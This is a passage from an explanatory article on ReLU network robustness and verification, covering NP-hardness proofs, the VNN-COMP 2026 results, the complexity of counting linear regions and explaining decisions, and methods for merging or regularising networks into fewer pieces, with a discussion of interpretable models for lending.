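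Bubeck and Sellke used the same reasoning to suggest that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of 2021. This prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which they assume is about a hundredth of the roughly 200,000 inputs in each image. One of the studies they cite puts it at about 40. Multiplying 40 by the 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. Bubeck and Sellke defend a larger effective dimension by arguing that data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

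Another option is to fit the training data less closely. The law applies whenever the training error is clearly below the noise level, although Dirksen and colleagues describe it as requiring an exact fit. If training stops before the error falls that low, the law does not apply, whatever the model's size. Bubeck and Sellke note that Rice, Wong and Kolter tested early stopping in adversarial training in 2020 and found that it worked.

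These theorems give little reason to expect that size alone makes language models robust. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their law suits transformers better because it does not need a finite Lipschitz constant, which attention generally lacks. But their theorem assumes that p is at least n. They cite the training recipe that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If each token counts as one example, p is only about a twentieth of n. An attacker also changes a language model's input by rewriting words, and the distance between pixel values has no obvious equivalent for text.

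## What can be computed from a full specification, and at what cost?

If all the weights of a trained network are known, there is a definite answer to whether it keeps its decision for a particular photograph. General theorems about size and steepness do not give that answer, and finding it is difficult because of the computing time required.

### Checking every input near a given one

Verification means proving that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For robustness, the set usually contains every input whose components each differ from those of a given input by at most ε, and the property is that the network's decision stays the same. Testing can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists, because the set contains infinitely many inputs.

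A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so checking whether any allowed change to the input can flip its decision is a finite problem. Across the allowed inputs, some units are always on, some are always off, and the remaining k are undecided, meaning they are on for some inputs and off for others. This gives at most 2^k activation patterns. For each pattern, the score is a linear function of the input, and linear programming finds its lowest value over the allowed inputs that produce that pattern. If the lowest value for every pattern is above the threshold, no allowed change can flip the decision. Twenty undecided units may require about a million linear programs, and 100 may require about 10³⁰.

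Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check (here, by running the network on the counterexample), but nobody knows a method that always finds one in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all of them.

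The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in another list. Each clause has three parts, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and at least one part must be true. A simple version of the translation needs only one hidden layer:

1. Make each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
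2. For each clause, add a unit that outputs 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if any part is true. For the clause above, this is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).
3. For each variable, add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and rises to ½ in between, so it penalises values that are neither true nor false.
4. Add everything up to get the score.

A choice of true and false that satisfies every clause has a score of 0. If no such choice exists, the score is at least 1 for every input, because rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 always leaves some clause false, and the penalties offset any reduction in that clause's output from using values in between. If the decision changes when the score falls below ½, an adversary who starts with every variable at ½ and can move each by up to ½ can flip the decision exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast and correct could therefore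 solve 3-SAT quickly.

This result concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues' own algorithm extends a standard method of linear programming. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the algorithm temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent and corrects this later. It considers the on and off cases separately only when necessary, and often it can avoid doing so.

### Bounds and branches

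The most successful verifiers now combine bound propagation, which calculates limits on each unit and on the score, with branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this works:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = 2.5 − A − B.

The decision changes when the score falls below 0. At (0, 0) the score is 2.5, and each input may move by up to 1. Both sums can then range from −2 to 2, so both units are undecided.

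The simplest bound treats the units separately. Each outputs at most 2, so the score is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is too low to show that the score stays positive. The bound is loose because A can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and B only when x₂ is −1.

A linear bound keeps track of this connection. For a sum z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Adding the lines for the two units gives

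A + B ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The score is therefore at least −0.5. This is closer but still not a proof, so the verifier splits on A:

- If A is off, B is still at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5. This case needs no further splitting.
- If A is on, it equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. With the linear bound for B, the score is at least 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can be as low as −0.5. The verifier has to split on B as well.
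  - If B is on, the score is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5.
  - If B is off, the score is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.5.

The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a larger network, settling one case early can rule out an enormous number of patterns.

A decision can be robust even when a bound fails to prove it. In this example, the decision holds for changes of up to 1.25 in each input, but the simplest bound guarantees it only up to 0.625 and the linear bound only up to 0.833.

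### What verifiers can settle in 2026

Verification tools compete every year, all attempting the same problems on comparable hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Most problems were about robustness, but others were about properties such as whether a controller keeps a system stable. For each problem, a tool had to declare the property proven or supply a counterexample within a time limit. It earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

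The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
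| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| SAT ReLU (3-SAT puzzles) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | About 100 seconds | 100% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 80.0% |
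| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

The overall share depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. Without safeNLP, the winner's share is 90.9%. But the designers of the last three benchmarks removed images that a simple linear bound could verify. None of these percentages is the chance of verifying an ordinary image.

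The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. The transformers contain attention and softmax, so a verifier has to bound smooth nonlinear functions as well as ReLUs.

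ACAS Xu shows how much verification has improved. Its 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, and α,β-CROWN often took only about two seconds per problem. Better hardware accounts for part of the gain.

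The SAT ReLU networks encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, using as many hidden units as the translation above. Four tools solved all of these randomly generated puzzles, although checking every combination of values for 100 variables would be infeasible. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, any method will probably take too long on some other puzzles.

SuperSimple, an entry that uses no branching, settled 1,551 problems, or 46%. It only searches for counterexamples with gradient steps and then tries linear bounds.

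### Problems that remain unsettled

Harder cases are common even among networks trained to be verifiable. For one of the benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000, about 5%. The two networks below classify CIFAR-10 images whose colour values may each change by up to 2/255.

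| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven robust and correct | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

Even with both sets of weights and 1,000 seconds per image, it is unclear which network is more robust. The standard network seems to be, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider network's between 60.3% and 74.6%.

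Two exact specifications of the same function can also differ in how much computation it takes to answer a question about them. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It turns units that are always on or always off into undecided ones. For example, any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so a pair of units can replace one that is always on, and a constant shift can put their switching point inside the allowed set. On a benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled only 78.3%.

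Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but tools can declare a property proven without supplying a proof. The organisers accept that answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT declared all 200 properties proven, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the benchmark is a weak test of correctness because its designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. ACT also received 10 penalties on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

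Many verifiers are designed for exact real numbers, but computers round numbers when they run a network. Near a decision boundary, different software can round differently and give different decisions. The 2026 organisers therefore fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, which makes the check repeatable but not valid for every computer. A complete specification of such borderline behaviour has to include the arithmetic as well as the weights.

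### The cost of counting linear pieces

Verification can skip pieces that a bound has already ruled out, but counting has to account for every piece. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, first had to settle what to count, because they found six different definitions in use. They illustrate the differences with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units. It computes

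f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

This network has 3, 4, 5 or 7 pieces, depending on the definition:

- It has seven activation patterns, counting two that occur only on half-lines, where y is exactly zero.
- Five of these patterns cover an area.
- The function uses three formulas: 0, −x and −y.
- The set where the formula is −y is not convex. If every piece must be convex, it has to be cut in two, which makes four pieces in all.

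The definition of a piece matters when researchers compare counts or combine theorems, and Stargalla and colleagues found minor errors in earlier papers that had mixed definitions. The six-unit network described earlier has 22 pieces by activation pattern but at most 19 by formula, because four of them share the formula zero.

Checking whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear piece is easy. If pieces are defined by the function the network computes, it is enough to group the units that switch at the same boundary and check whether their bends cancel, as they do in ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle, a task generally thought to be harder than finding one solution.

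With two or more hidden layers, even telling whether the function has more than one piece is NP-hard. Adding a second layer to the 3-SAT network, with a single unit that computes ReLU(½ − score), shows roughly why. If the puzzle has no solution, the score is at least 1 everywhere and the new unit always outputs zero, so the function has one piece. If the puzzle has a solution, the unit's output is positive near it, so the function has more than one piece. This argument covers inputs between 0 and 1, and extra units can handle the rest. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can estimate the number of pieces to within an exponential factor.

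Memory is less of an obstacle. For three of the definitions, the memory needed to count the pieces grows only polynomially, because a program can check them one at a time without storing them. The exact counts in earlier sections were feasible because they covered only lines and flat slices, which cross far fewer pieces than the whole input space contains.

### The cost of an explanation

Complexity theory can also compare types of model by how hard their decisions are to explain. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) do this for models with binary inputs and outputs in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call one type of model more "c-interpretable" than another for a given question if answering that question falls into a lower complexity class for the first type than for the second.

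One question is which features are enough to guarantee a decision, whatever the values of the others. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady income, 3 for owning a home, 2 for a long credit history and 1 for being an existing customer, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant has everything except a long credit history and scores 8. Income and home ownership guarantee 7 points, and income and being a customer guarantee 5, so either pair is sufficient. No single feature is enough, so the smallest sufficient sets have two features.

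Because contributions add up in a linear model, a smallest sufficient set of features can be found by ranking the features by the points they guarantee and adding them in order until the total is high enough. In a neural network, the value of one feature can depend on all the others. Checking whether a set is sufficient is then a verification problem, in which the chosen inputs stay fixed while the rest vary. Finding the smallest set means solving many such problems.

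| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest features that must change to reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

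Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete ones instantly. In this table, the network is never easier to analyse than the linear model or the tree, which supports the usual view that networks are less interpretable. But the order of the other two depends on the question, since trees are harder for the second and linear models are harder for the third.

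The order also changes when the question is about the whole model. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) looked for features that determine the decision for every input. For linear models, this is harder than explaining one decision, while for trees and neural networks it is easier. The lending example shows why it is harder for linear models. Being an existing customer matters only if some combination of the other features adds up to exactly 4 points. A steady income does so here, but with hundreds of large, irregular weights, deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete.

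Combining simple models can make explanations hard to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) shows that some explanations remain easy to compute for a small, fixed number of decision trees, but can be intractable for even a fixed number of linear models. Two trees with 100 leaves each can merge into one with at most 10,000 leaves, which a computer can search quickly, but linear models that vote have no such compact merged form.

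The search for circuits inside a network has similar limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied problems such as finding the smallest part of a network that reproduces its behaviour. They proved that many of these problems are intractable, and that several remain so even when an approximate answer would do. Searches like those of Gao and colleagues can still find useful circuits, but there is no general guarantee that these are the smallest.

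Explanations can become practical to compute if a program looks for a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, rather than the smallest sufficient set. The program starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping those whose release could change the decision. For an image with 784 pixels, this takes 784 verification problems instead of a search through 2⁷⁸⁴ sets, though each problem may still be hard. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, reduces the computation further by first checking a smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original.

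These classifications measure computing time, not how easy the answer is to read. Suppose a linear model has 100,000 yes-or-no features, each worth one point, and accepts any input with at least 5,000 points. A computer can find a smallest sufficient set for an accepted input in a fraction of a second, but that set contains 5,000 features, too many for a person to take in, even though the model's whole rule fits in one sentence.

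## Can a network be trained or simplified into fewer, more usable pieces?

Developers can shorten a network's list of formulas by merging similar ones after training. They can also train the network to have fewer pieces, or larger ones around the data. Merging produces a new model that replaces the network, whereas a network trained under such constraints still has its own exact formulas.

### Merging similar formulas

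Sudjianto and colleagues merge the local linear models they extract from a network in four steps:

1. Find the centre of each piece by averaging its training rows, and link each piece to its nearest neighbours.
2. Repeatedly join the two linked groups with the most similar coefficients and constants until K groups remain. They try values of K from 1 to 20.
3. Absorb any group with too few rows (they suggest a threshold of 30) into the nearest larger group.
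4. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the rows in each group, with a penalty on large coefficients if there are many features.

The links in the first step stop the method from joining two formulas that look alike but apply to distant parts of the data.

A further proposal, flattening, turns the merged formulas into a small ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Each group's formula supplies the weights and bias of one hidden unit. A regression sets the output weights, and a short period of ordinary training then adjusts the whole network.

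The table gives average test results over 100 runs. For comparison, the last column shows a network that started from random weights and is the same size as the flattened one. Lower is better for squared error and higher is better for AUC.

| Dataset | Measure | Groups | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave | Squared error | 10.3 | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 0.3351 |
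| CoCircles | AUC | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.828 |
| BostonHouse | Squared error | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 0.0132 |
| FicoHeloc | AUC | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.755 |

On FicoHeloc, merging usually left one or two groups, so the result was close to a plain logistic regression. Its AUC was 0.005 higher than the network's, which is less than the typical variation between runs, so a simple model would have been enough for this dataset. On BostonHouse, the error rose by only 7%. But on CoCircles the AUC fell by 0.045, and on ChirpWave the error rose by almost half, because a few straight pieces fit a ring or a fast wave poorly.

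The original formulas come from the network's weights and reproduce its output exactly, but the refitting in step 4 takes the coefficients from the data, so the merged formulas can give the same input a different score. A bank that refused a loan because of the network's score therefore cannot give the merged formula as the reason. It could use the merged model to make the decision, but that would replace the network rather than explain it.

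Refitting can also make the output less stable. A ReLU network's output never jumps, but separately fitted formulas can give different values where their groups meet. For example, the best straight line for y = x² between 0 and 1 gives 0.83 at x = 1, while the best line between 1 and 3 gives 0.33 there. A merged model can have jumps like this between its groups, so a tiny change to an input near a jump can abruptly change its score. Sudjianto and colleagues measured accuracy but not this kind of stability.

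Flattening removes the jumps because the result is again a ReLU network, which is continuous, but it makes the formulas harder to read. Several hidden units can be on at once, so an input's score no longer comes from a single group's formula. With two inputs and nine hidden units, a flattened network can have up to 46 pieces.

Refitting allows ordinary statistics, such as confidence intervals. In the largest merged group for CoCircles, the coefficient on the first input is 4.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.80 to 5.92. This interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes the group was fixed in advance, whereas the network and the merging procedure produced the group using the same labelled data.

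### Merging a model of home-loan defaults

Sudjianto and colleagues also applied the method to a network that predicts which home loans will default. The network had 55 inputs and two hidden layers of five units, and they balanced the data so that defaults and non-defaults were equally common. Unwrapping gave 62 pieces, 14 of which contained only one loan or only loans of one class. Merging reduced these 62 pieces to three groups.

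| Group | Training rows | Share that defaulted | AUC on its own rows | AUC on all training rows | Features that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,602 | 46.0% | 0.831 | 0.854 | Credit score, loan size relative to house value |
| 2 | 747 | 90.4% | 0.680 | 0.584 | Whether the borrower is behind on payments |
| 3 | 219 | 14.6% | 0.987 | 0.736 | Whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis |

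The original network had a test AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.839 for the merged model and 0.837 for the flattened version, which has only three hidden units. These gains are uncertain because the paper's text also gives the original network an AUC of 0.843, which would make both simplified models slightly worse.

Lenders would recognise these groups as borrowers with middling, poor and good credit. However, group 3 contains only about 32 defaults, too few to estimate 55 coefficients well even with a penalty, so its AUC of 0.987 may come from overfitting. The formula for group 1 alone also ranks all the training borrowers as well (0.854) as the three formulas together (0.853), so one logistic regression may be enough to rank borrowers by risk here too.

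The merged model also still depends on the original network. To score a new borrower, a computer runs the network to find the borrower's activation pattern, then uses a table to find which of the three formulas goes with that pattern. A reader can follow the chosen formula but would need to examine the network's hidden units to see why it was chosen. The gate that Cheng and colleagues added to their groups addresses this problem, but it sometimes picks the wrong group.

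### Sparse weights

The oldest way to simplify a network during training is to penalise its weights. L1 regularisation adds this term to the loss:

λ × (the sum of the sizes of all the weights, ignoring their signs).

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on squared weights hardly affects a weight that is already small, but the L1 penalty pushes every weight toward zero with equal force, so many of them become zero.

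*Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* applies L1 regularisation to a network trained on CoCircles. With a suitable λ, the network had just over ten non-trivial formulas, whose boundaries roughly traced the circle. Merging produced a similar number of groups, but the sparse network's formulas explain its decisions exactly because they are the ones it computes.

Sparse weights do not always mean fewer pieces. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) trained networks with five layers of 25 units to copy a smooth surface with several hills and valleys. The networks averaged 6,717 pieces without L1 regularisation and 8,560 with it. The penalty was weak (λ = 0.00001), and a stronger one might have had a different effect.

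### Removing pieces to speed up optimisation

Plate and colleagues wanted fewer pieces to make optimisation easier rather than to make the network easier to interpret. Chemical engineers often train a network to imitate a slow simulation and then search for the inputs that give the best output. As in verification, the solver has to account for whether each ReLU unit is on or off, and the search can take hours.

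The region reduction method changes a trained network without retraining it. It first runs a large sample of inputs through the network and records how often each unit is on.

1. If a unit is on for at most 10% of the sample, lower its bias until it is off for the whole sample, then delete it. Skip the unit if this would take too large a change.
2. If two units in a layer have almost proportional outputs, replace one with a multiple of the other.
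3. If a unit is on for at least 90% of the sample, raise its bias until it is always on there. The solver can then treat it as linear.

After each change, the method adjusts the biases in the next layer to cancel the average error. On a small random network with two inputs, the three steps reduced the number of pieces from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44.

The table shows averages over five networks of each kind for the hills-and-valleys surface. R² measures how well a network fits the surface (1 is perfect), and the times show how long the solver takes to find the surface's lowest point. In the last column, the solver also receives tighter limits on each unit's sum. The distilled network has 20% fewer units than the original.

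| Network | Pieces | R² | Solving time | With tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | 147 s | 49 s |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 49 s | 20 s |
| Distilled | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 21 s | 6 s |
| Original, trained with L1 | 8,560 | 0.9998 | 10 s | 3 s |
| Trained with L1, then region-reduced | 7,045 | 0.9859 | 10 s | 2 s |

Region reduction removed 16% to 18% of the pieces and made the search three times as fast for networks trained without L1. But tighter limits alone gave the original network the same speed-up without changing its function. Distillation removed more pieces than region reduction and preserved more accuracy, but it took 765 seconds per network rather than under 3.

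Plate and colleagues argue that the number of pieces strongly affects solving time, but the L1 networks had the most pieces and were among the fastest to solve. They note that L1 regularisation can also make more units stay on or off and tighten the limits on their sums, and this may matter more than the number of pieces.

The benefit was clearer on larger networks. For a model of biomass gasification with eight layers of 30 units, the solver finished none of the five original networks within two hours but finished all five region-reduced versions in about two and a half minutes each. In a design problem for an aviation-fuel plant with three embedded networks, region reduction cut the solving time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were usually within 1% of the reference. In two cases it left the problem with no solution, probably because small errors in the predicted product shares broke the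 rule that they add up to one.

A network with 5,670 pieces is no easier to read than one with 6,717. Region reduction also does not aim at robustness. After its bias changed, a deleted unit was off for every input in the sample, but it may have been on for other inputs, and the network's output can change for those. A proof that the reduced network is robust therefore does not carry over to the original.

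### Larger pieces around the data

Work from 2018 and 2019 focused less on the total number of pieces and more on the space around each training example. The distance from an input x to a unit's boundary is |z|/‖∇z‖, where z is the unit's sum, so training can enlarge the piece around x by increasing |z| or shrinking the gradient.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) did this to make explanations more stable. In simplified form, their loss adds the following term for each training example:

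λ × the sum over units of [‖∇z‖² + C × max(0, 1 − |z|)].

The first part makes each unit's sum change slowly with the input. The second penalises any sum within 1 of zero, and C sets the balance between the two. Only the units with the largest penalties were included, to concentrate on those most likely to switch. The resulting networks had much larger neighbourhoods in which the coefficients provably stayed the same, with little loss of accuracy.

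This makes an explanation more useful, because what-if calculations stay exact for larger changes to the input. It does not make the explanation shorter. It also does not guarantee a robust decision, because the term ignores the margin.

Croce and colleagues dealt with this by adding the margin. Let d_B be the distance from x to the edge of its piece, and d_D the distance at which the local formula would change the decision. Their penalty is

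max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where γ_B and γ_D are the distances they want to reach. Once an example is that far from both, the penalty is zero. In the six-unit network, the input (0, 1) is 0.481 from the edge of its piece and, if the decision changes when the output crosses 1, 0.253 from a different decision. If both targets are 0.5, the penalty is 0.038 + 0.494 = 0.532, and nearly all of it comes from the margin. In practice, they average the first part over several of the nearest boundaries, because moving only the nearest one away would leave the next one almost as close.

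In experiments by Croce and colleagues, this method gave better guarantees than adversarial training and was competitive with the best methods of the time. For some test images, the pieces were large enough for them to compute the smallest harmful change exactly. The robust networks made more mistakes on unaltered images, especially on CIFAR-10. Of the methods described here, this one is the strongest candidate for improving both robustness and the range over which an explanation holds, though they aimed only to improve robustness.

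Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) trained networks to be easier to verify. For a unit whose sum lies between l and u over all the allowed changes to an input, they add the term

−tanh(1 + l × u).

If l and u, the lower and upper bounds on a unit's sum, have the same sign, the unit cannot switch. Their product is then positive and the term is close to −1, which lowers the loss. If the sum ranges from −2 to 2, the product is −4 and the term is about +1. Training therefore favours units that stay on or stay off for every allowed change to the input, which leaves the verifier with fewer units that could switch.

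"Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability" reported that sparse weights alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and that adding a training term that reduces the number of undecided units made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. The term does not itself make a network robust, since a fragile linear classifier has no undecided units either. The paper therefore combined it with training methods that aim for robustness. The combination allows a verifier to prove more of the robustness that a network already has.

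### More pieces around the data

Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, aim for the opposite. They want more pieces near the data early in training, so that the network has more local formulas with which to fit it. Lee and colleagues penalised sums close to zero, but region seeding penalises sums far from zero:

α × η × the sum over layers of [λ_ℓ × the average of ‖u_ℓ‖/n_ℓ].

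Here u_ℓ is the list of sums entering the units of layer ℓ, n_ℓ is the number of units, and the average runs over a batch of training examples. The overall strength α was 0.01 in the small experiments. The layer weights λ_ℓ were larger for earlier layers, and η fell steadily from 1 to 0 during training, which phased out the penalty.

Wei and colleagues prove that if a unit's sum at an input is small enough relative to its gradient, the unit's boundary crosses a given neighbourhood of that input. Under some technical conditions, every such boundary adds at least one piece there. A small sum alone does not guarantee a nearby boundary, because dividing a unit's weights and bias by ten makes its sum ten times smaller without moving the boundary. The researchers therefore also measured the distances directly on a toy dataset and found that the boundaries had moved closer to the data.

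On toy datasets with two inputs, exact counts confirmed that seeding increased the number of pieces. On ImageNet, seeding raised the accuracy of three convolutional networks early in training and left their final accuracy about the same or slightly higher. A vision transformer showed the same pattern even though its smooth activation functions give it no linear pieces, so the extra pieces may not be the reason for the faster start. Keeping the sums small could help training in some other way.

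More pieces make a list of formulas longer, and boundaries closer to the data shrink the area in which each explanation holds. The effect on robustness is harder to predict. Humayun and colleagues found that robustness improved late in training, as the number of pieces around the data fell. The seeding penalty may not prevent this, since it fades over time, but the ImageNet experiments measured only accuracy and loss, so they don't show whether it does.

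### Choosing an interpretable model from the start

If a logistic regression predicts defaults as well as a network does, a lender could use the regression. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued more generally in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or credit, instead of trying to explain black-box models.

Part of her argument is that if an explanation disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases, users cannot tell which cases those are, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. An explanation that always agreed would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. The unwrapped FicoHeloc network complicates this second point, because its 7,423 formulas match the network exactly on the training rows but are unreadable. The result still supports her conclusion, since even an exact explanation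 made after training may be useless.

She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the features are meaningful, as in most tabular data, many different models often fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. In the FICO challenge that produced the FicoHeloc data, her team submitted an interpretable model and reported that black-box models were hardly more accurate. The merging results for the same data agree with this.

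A logistic regression can separate the two rings of CoCircles, which seem to be a counterexample, if someone adds the squared distance from the centre as a feature. The model then needs only that feature and a constant. Interpretable models often depend on a person finding such a feature. These features are much harder to find for raw images, where Rudin's own group used neural networks designed to justify each label by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images.

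Banks have a practical reason to agree with her, because American regulators expect them to show that a model is conceptually sound. A lender should be able to check, for instance, that a higher credit score lowers the predicted risk. But *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* holds that classical models predict less well on complex data, and recommends neural networks with built-in constraints. One of these, GAMI-Net, adds up the outputs of many small networks, each taking one or two features, so a user can plot every effect as a curve or a heat map. In the paper, GAMI-Net's own designers give it three and a half stars out of four for both local and global interpretability, one star above sparse ReLU networks on the global rating.

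Critics question whether interpretability deserves this priority. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials had shown that it was effective. In his view, testing a system's accuracy carefully matters more than explaining how it works. His argument is strongest where trials can cover the conditions the system will face, and weaker where those conditions change or someone chooses inputs to make it fail.

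Readable models may also help their users less than expected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people predictions of apartment prices from linear models and varied the number of features and whether the coefficients were visible. People who saw a model with few features and visible coefficients were better at predicting its output. But visible coefficients made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Trained loan officers or doctors might do better than these volunteers.

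Choosing an interpretable model does not settle robustness either, as the easily fooled logistic regression for handwritten 3s and 7s showed.
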